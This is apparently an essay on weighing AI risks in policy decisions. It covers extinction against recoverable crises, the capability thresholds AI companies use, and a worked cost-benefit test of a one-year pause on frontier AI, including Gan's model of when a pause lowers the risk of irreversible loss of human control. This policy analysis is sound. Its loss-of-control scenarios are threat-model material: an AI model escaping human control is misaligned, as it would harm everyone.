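If $W$ is 3, wide use is worse when the crisis raises the later risk by more than about 0.67 percentage points. This threshold never exceeds one percentage point, however large $W$ is. Even a person who cares enormously about permanence should therefore prefer the giant project if they think the recoverable crisis would raise the later risk by more than one percentage point.

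Permanence also matters if the government runs the policy for several years. Suppose the stated risks apply each year for ten years and the government can stop after a disaster. With wide use, it would expect one crisis and 80 million deaths if it never stopped, but 0.65 crises and 52 million deaths if it stopped after the first crisis. The giant project's expected toll would still be almost 80 million, because its first disaster would be extinction and stopping afterward would save no one.

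### Alternatives to a single number

A government doesn't have to choose between one total and no calculation at all. The table compares three alternatives.

| Method | How it would treat the two policies | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate measures | List expected deaths, extinction risk and effects on later risk side by side | Someone still has to weigh them when they conflict |
| One total with a limit on permanent harm | Reject any policy above a set risk of extinction, then choose the best total among the rest | A tiny change in an uncertain estimate can reverse the decision |
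| A range of weights | Calculate the total for every reasonable value of $W$ | The policies may remain unranked |

Separate measures are enough when one policy is better on at least one of them and worse on none. If wide use and the giant project had the same expected deaths, but the giant project had a higher total risk of extinction, people could reject the giant project without agreeing on $W$.

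A limit suits people who think that no ordinary benefit could justify more than a certain chance of permanent harm. A limit of 0.05%, for example, would rule out the giant project. It would also have to cover how wide use affects later extinction risk, or the government would approve a policy that was just as dangerous but took longer to cause harm. Setting a separate limit for each project isn't enough either, because 100 projects that each carried an independent 0.05% risk would together have nearly a 5% chance of causing extinction.

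People can often agree on a policy even if they disagree about $W$. If the crisis would raise later extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points, wide use is better for every $W$ above 2, so someone who thinks extinction is three times as bad as the deaths it causes and someone who thinks it is a million times as bad could both support wide use. If the crisis would raise the risk by 1.5 points, the giant project is better whatever $W$ is.

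This method also fits incomplete preferences. Economists have shown that if the other conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem hold, a set of scales can represent such preferences, with one gamble better than another when it scores higher on every scale. When the scales give different rankings, the calculation doesn't settle the decision, and the people deciding have to give some other reason for their choice.

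In practice, AI companies mostly use separate measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cyberattacks, which is above High. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although without safeguards it could give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

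With such thresholds, staff know which safeguards to add without having to decide how many cyberattacks are as bad as one pandemic. The thresholds aren't absolute limits, since OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. They are also based on what a model can do rather than how much harm is likely. And they can miss combinations of capabilities, since a model that fell just short of both a cyber threshold and a biological one might be more dangerous than a model that crossed only one.

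The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, likewise discusses misuse, malfunctions and wider social risks separately, so a minister can see how good the evidence is for each. To divide a safety budget among them, the minister still has to decide how much each one matters.

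## A one-year delay worked through

Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate is about technological progress in general, but people soon applied it to AI. In June 2026 Séb Krier (2026), who works on AI policy, praised the estimate and wrote that talk of pausing AI makes him think of the enormous value lost over time, the poverty that would persist and the deaths from delays in medical advances. He thought some version of a pause might be worth considering, but that it should require strong evidence. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected to counting long-run benefits without long-run costs.

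The long-run harms of AI might still be smaller than its benefits, so Wiblin's objection doesn't show that a pause would be worthwhile. To find out, one has to include both in the same calculation. Suppose the US government is deciding whether to delay frontier AI by a year. The calculation starts with Americans alive today, because Clancy's simple estimate covers only them. His figures for income and health come from data, but the effects of the delay on each risk and the sizes of the setbacks are invented.

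### Lost progress against the risk of extinction

Clancy valued a 5% boost to one year's progress at about $1.2 trillion, so losing the whole year's progress would cost about 20 times as much, or $24 trillion. Each American's income would be $1,800 lower for 25 years, and their life would be about five weeks shorter.

At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and each percentage point of extinction risk costs $34 trillion. The delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by

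$$\frac{24}{3{,}400}\approx0.7\%$$

A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7 percentage points. This estimate is rougher because scaling up a value of life derived from small risks overstates what people could pay to avoid large ones.

Advanced AI might also produce much more progress in a year than people make now. If a one-year delay meant losing five times an ordinary year's progress, the loss would be $120 trillion and the break-even point would rise to about 3.5 points.

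The result depends just as much on the dollar value assigned to a life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how people might lose control of AI, draws on a 2004 estimate by Richard Posner that used $50,000 a life. At that value, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $17 trillion, which is less than the value of one year of progress, so no reduction in extinction risk could justify the delay. This seems to count more against the $50,000 figure than against the delay. The $10 million figure is consistent with Clancy's side of the calculation, because 40 years of life at his $282,000 a year come to $11.3 million.

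Posner put the total cost of human extinction at $600 trillion for the whole world. The $24 trillion covers only Americans, so dividing it by Posner's total would give a meaningless break-even point of 4 percentage points.

### Barnett's two trade-offs

Barnett has said that a one-year delay would seem clearly worthwhile to him if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not think the same of a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI could have saved might die of disease and old age.

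The calculation supports both of Barnett's judgements. The first delay gains $340 trillion and costs $24 trillion, or $120 trillion if AI would have made progress five times as fast. The second gains $34 trillion and costs at least $240 trillion. But the first removes ten percentage points of risk per year of delay, and the second removes a tenth of a point. The break-even values of 0.7 and 3.5 points per year both lie between these, so people who accept both judgements could still disagree about almost any realistic proposal.

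Counting deaths instead of dollars gives a similar threshold. About 62 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. If AI would have prevented every death during the year of delay, the delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 0.8 points. The similarity to the dollar threshold of 0.7 points is a coincidence, since the dollar figure assumes only ordinary medical progress. If AI would have saved a tenth of those people, the threshold would be 0.08 points.

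### Adding a recoverable setback

Suppose the delay also gives banks and power companies time to test their AI systems, making a serious failure five percentage points less likely. The failure would cut American output, now $30.6 trillion a year, by 10%. The table shows the value of preventing the failure. For simplicity, it ignores discounting and growth, and stops after 25 years to match Clancy's calculation.

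| How long the loss lasts | Total loss ($ trillion) | Value of making it 5 points less likely ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first year counted (headline size) | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| The gap closes at 10% a year | 28 | 1.4 |
| All 25 years | 76.5 | 3.8 |

Using the headline size could understate this setback by a factor of 25, but the mistake would rarely change the decision, because $3.8 trillion is much smaller than the $24 trillion of lost progress. Including the full amount lowers the break-even cut in extinction risk only from 0.7 points to 0.6.

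A setback that killed people would matter far more. If it killed a tenth of Americans, the deaths alone would cost $340 trillion, and making it five percentage points less likely would be worth $17 trillion. Together with the reduction in expected lasting output loss, that would offset most of the cost of the delay, even if extinction risk did not change. Because those deaths are part of the disaster's headline size, the worst recoverable disasters may matter to people alive today mainly for their immediate harm, with lasting economic damage important mainly in disasters that kill few people.

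A delay could also cause a setback. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that AI-related spending accounts for about half of American economic growth by some estimates. Losing one percentage point of growth for a year would cost about $0.3 trillion in that year. The larger danger is that investors who had borrowed heavily would default and start a financial crisis. If a sudden halt made a lasting 10% loss five percentage points more likely, the expected loss would exactly cancel the benefit of the extra testing.

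### A setback that leads to a second attempt

A collapse might force civilisation to develop advanced AI a second time, whereas a 10% fall in output wouldn't. Suppose the delay makes such a collapse five percentage points less likely, and that the second attempt would carry a 10% risk of extinction. The delay then reduces later extinction risk by 5% × 10%, or half a percentage point.

If only people now alive count and rebuilding takes a century, this is worth nothing. If the people alive at the second attempt count equally, and they are as numerous as Americans today, it is worth $17 trillion. Every later generation that extinction would prevent adds another $17 trillion, so after a few generations it becomes the largest item in the sum.

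But an analyst who counts later generations on this side must also count them in the cost of the delay. Suppose nobody ever makes up the lost year of progress. At today's incomes, each future American would lose $1,800 a year over a 40-year working life, plus about five weeks of life. Together these losses are worth around $100,000 a person, or $34 trillion a generation, which is twice the value of avoiding the second attempt.

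So the second attempt dominates only if people eventually make up the lost year, as Davidson's argument about missed ideas suggests they might. The break-even cut in the direct risk of extinction depends on the same condition. With ten more generations in the sum, it falls to about 0.06 points if the present generation bears the whole loss. If the loss is permanent, it rises to about 1 point and stays there no matter how many generations are added.

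### Which inputs change the answer

For Americans alive today, the net benefit of the delay in trillions of dollars is

$$34x+S-24m$$

Here $x$ is the reduction in extinction risk in percentage points, $S$ is the value of making recoverable setbacks less likely, and $m$ is the progress lost, in years of ordinary progress. The table starts with $S=3.8$ and $m=1$ and changes one assumption at a time.

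| Assumption | Net benefit if the delay cuts extinction risk by 1 point ($ trillion) | If it cuts it by 0.5 points ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +13.8 | −3.2 |
| Only the first year of the setback counts | +10.2 | −6.8 |
| The setback would also kill a tenth of Americans | +30.8 | +13.8 |
| The delay costs five times as much progress | −82.2 | −99.2 |
| The delay stops only a tenth of the year's progress | +35.4 | +18.4 |
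| There is a 10% chance that the delay lasts ten years | −7.8 | −24.8 |
| The delay prevents a second attempt, as above, and one later generation counts | +30.8 | +13.8 |

Halving the reduction in extinction risk reverses the answer, as does changing how much progress is lost to the delay, but counting the setback at its stated size does not.

The row for a longer delay assumes that the extra nine years bring no further safety. Such an extension is possible. The online essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes how governments might write a long pause into law out of the kind of fear people now have of human cloning.

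The last row assumes that people make up the lost year of progress before the second attempt, and it leaves out the harm of the collapse itself.

### Counting one loss twice

A setback that makes a country poorer also leaves it with fewer options, but recording both the lost output and the lost options counts the same loss twice. Suppose an AI failure costs $3 trillion in lost output, and the government cancels a $100 billion programme to protect the power grid as a result. The money for the programme was part of the $3 trillion, so adding $100 billion to the total would count it again.

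The second loss should be counted separately if it would remain after somebody repaid the first. If the government got its $3 trillion back, it could restart the programme. But if an attacker had published the grid's secret designs during the failure, no amount of money would make them secret again, so that loss should be counted separately. If the cancelled programme would have prevented later disasters whose damage exceeded the programme's cost, the difference should be counted too.

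Double counting can also inflate the estimated cost of a delay. Large American companies have gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, according to NDTV, and most of that gain belongs to companies whose future depends on AI. Share prices reflect expected profits, which come out of future output, so adding a fall in share prices to the income lost through slower progress counts some of the same money twice.

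### Using different horizons

Clancy's figure includes 25 years of higher income. An opponent of delay who compares it with only the first year of a blackout could understate the blackout's harm by a factor of up to 25. A supporter of delay can make the opposite mistake by counting every life that extinction would prevent over a billion years but only the first year of lost income, $0.6 trillion instead of $15 trillion.

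This was Wiblin's complaint. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to write beside each entry which people it covers and for how many years. If the sum is limited to living Americans, the analyst has to remove any entry that includes foreigners or people born next century, or else add those people to every other entry.

### Treating a pause as a halt to all progress

The $24 trillion is the value of everything Americans would discover in a year, including drugs and batteries that don't depend on frontier AI. A year without new frontier models would stop only part of that, but it would also prevent any extra progress the new models would have made possible, which could be much larger. The cost of the delay is the difference between the value of progress with the new models and without them.

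Some proposals for a delay would let much AI activity continue. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that countries could still benefit economically from using AI. IFP, a think tank, has a more limited proposal. If automated AI research becomes too dangerous, it proposes that companies should have incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research into safety or new uses of AI.

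It is unclear how much this would save. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked what the economy would lose if frontier training stopped but people could still fine-tune models, reorganise companies around them and use data centres more efficiently. He had not seen a great analysis of the question.

In a discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an online essay, one participant predicted that growth would rise well above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stayed at its 2027 level, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. Another participant strongly doubted this. If the prediction is right, a pause from 2027 would lose only the growth beyond that rate. Under Clancy's method, if frontier AI accounted for a tenth of a year's ordinary progress, a one-year delay would cost $2.4 trillion and would break even if it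 cut extinction risk by 0.07 percentage points.

### Assuming that delay lowers risk

Barnett doubts that a pause would make AI much safer. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and that a halt would interrupt that process. His examples fit faults that do limited damage and are easy to notice. They are less reassuring if the first failure could be irreversible, though even with that risk, researchers might learn more from studying stronger models than from waiting.

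Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models when a pause helps. His scenario covers the 18 months from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Some danger comes from running the current model, and some comes from training a stronger one. During a pause, only the first continues, while safety research reduces both dangers later. If development then resumes at its old pace, the value of a month's pause is roughly

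$$v=mA-w$$

$A$ is the danger still ahead, $m$ is the share of $A$ that a month of safety research removes, and $w$ is the danger of running the current model for another month. If the research achieves nothing, $m$ is zero and the pause only adds danger.

Gan takes his starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI is developed at full speed and 40% under strict safety rules. He treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and works out how productive safety research would have to be to account for the lower risk. The next table applies his formula to lower starting risks and to research that is half as productive.

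| Risk without a pause | Points removed by a 12-month pause | Points removed if research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 | 18 |
| 25% | 15 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. If that means everyone dies, the pause passes the 0.7-point test when the starting risk is above about 1.1%, and the 3.5-point test when it is above about 5.6%. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, as many AI researchers do, should support the pause if AI would bring only ordinary progress, and oppose it if AI would bring five times as much. But the table isn't evidence that a pause works, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgement.

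The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. An early pause protects against all of it while people run a fairly weak model. With the usual amount of safety research, pausing after about month 16 adds risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still ahead.

Computing power may also build up during a pause, creating an overhang that lets companies advance very quickly afterwards. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that there is little or no overhang now, because new AI methods have arrived about as soon as computers could run them. A long pause might create one.

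In Gan's model, the build-up can help. An early 12-month pause would cut the risk by 4.7 points even if it taught researchers nothing, because the laboratory would later spend less time running each dangerous model. The same pause would raise the risk if it began after about month 13. These results assume that the danger of training stronger models rises only in proportion to speed. If rushing made each step more dangerous, even the early pause could do harm.

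Finally, a policy meant to cause a one-year delay may cause a much shorter one. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), calculates that halving the share of computing power used for research would add only about four months to the 18, because total computing power keeps growing. If a single company slowed down, its rivals would slow down too, but by less. Before crediting the policy with a full year's reduction in risk, an analyst should check that the most advanced models would arrive a year later.
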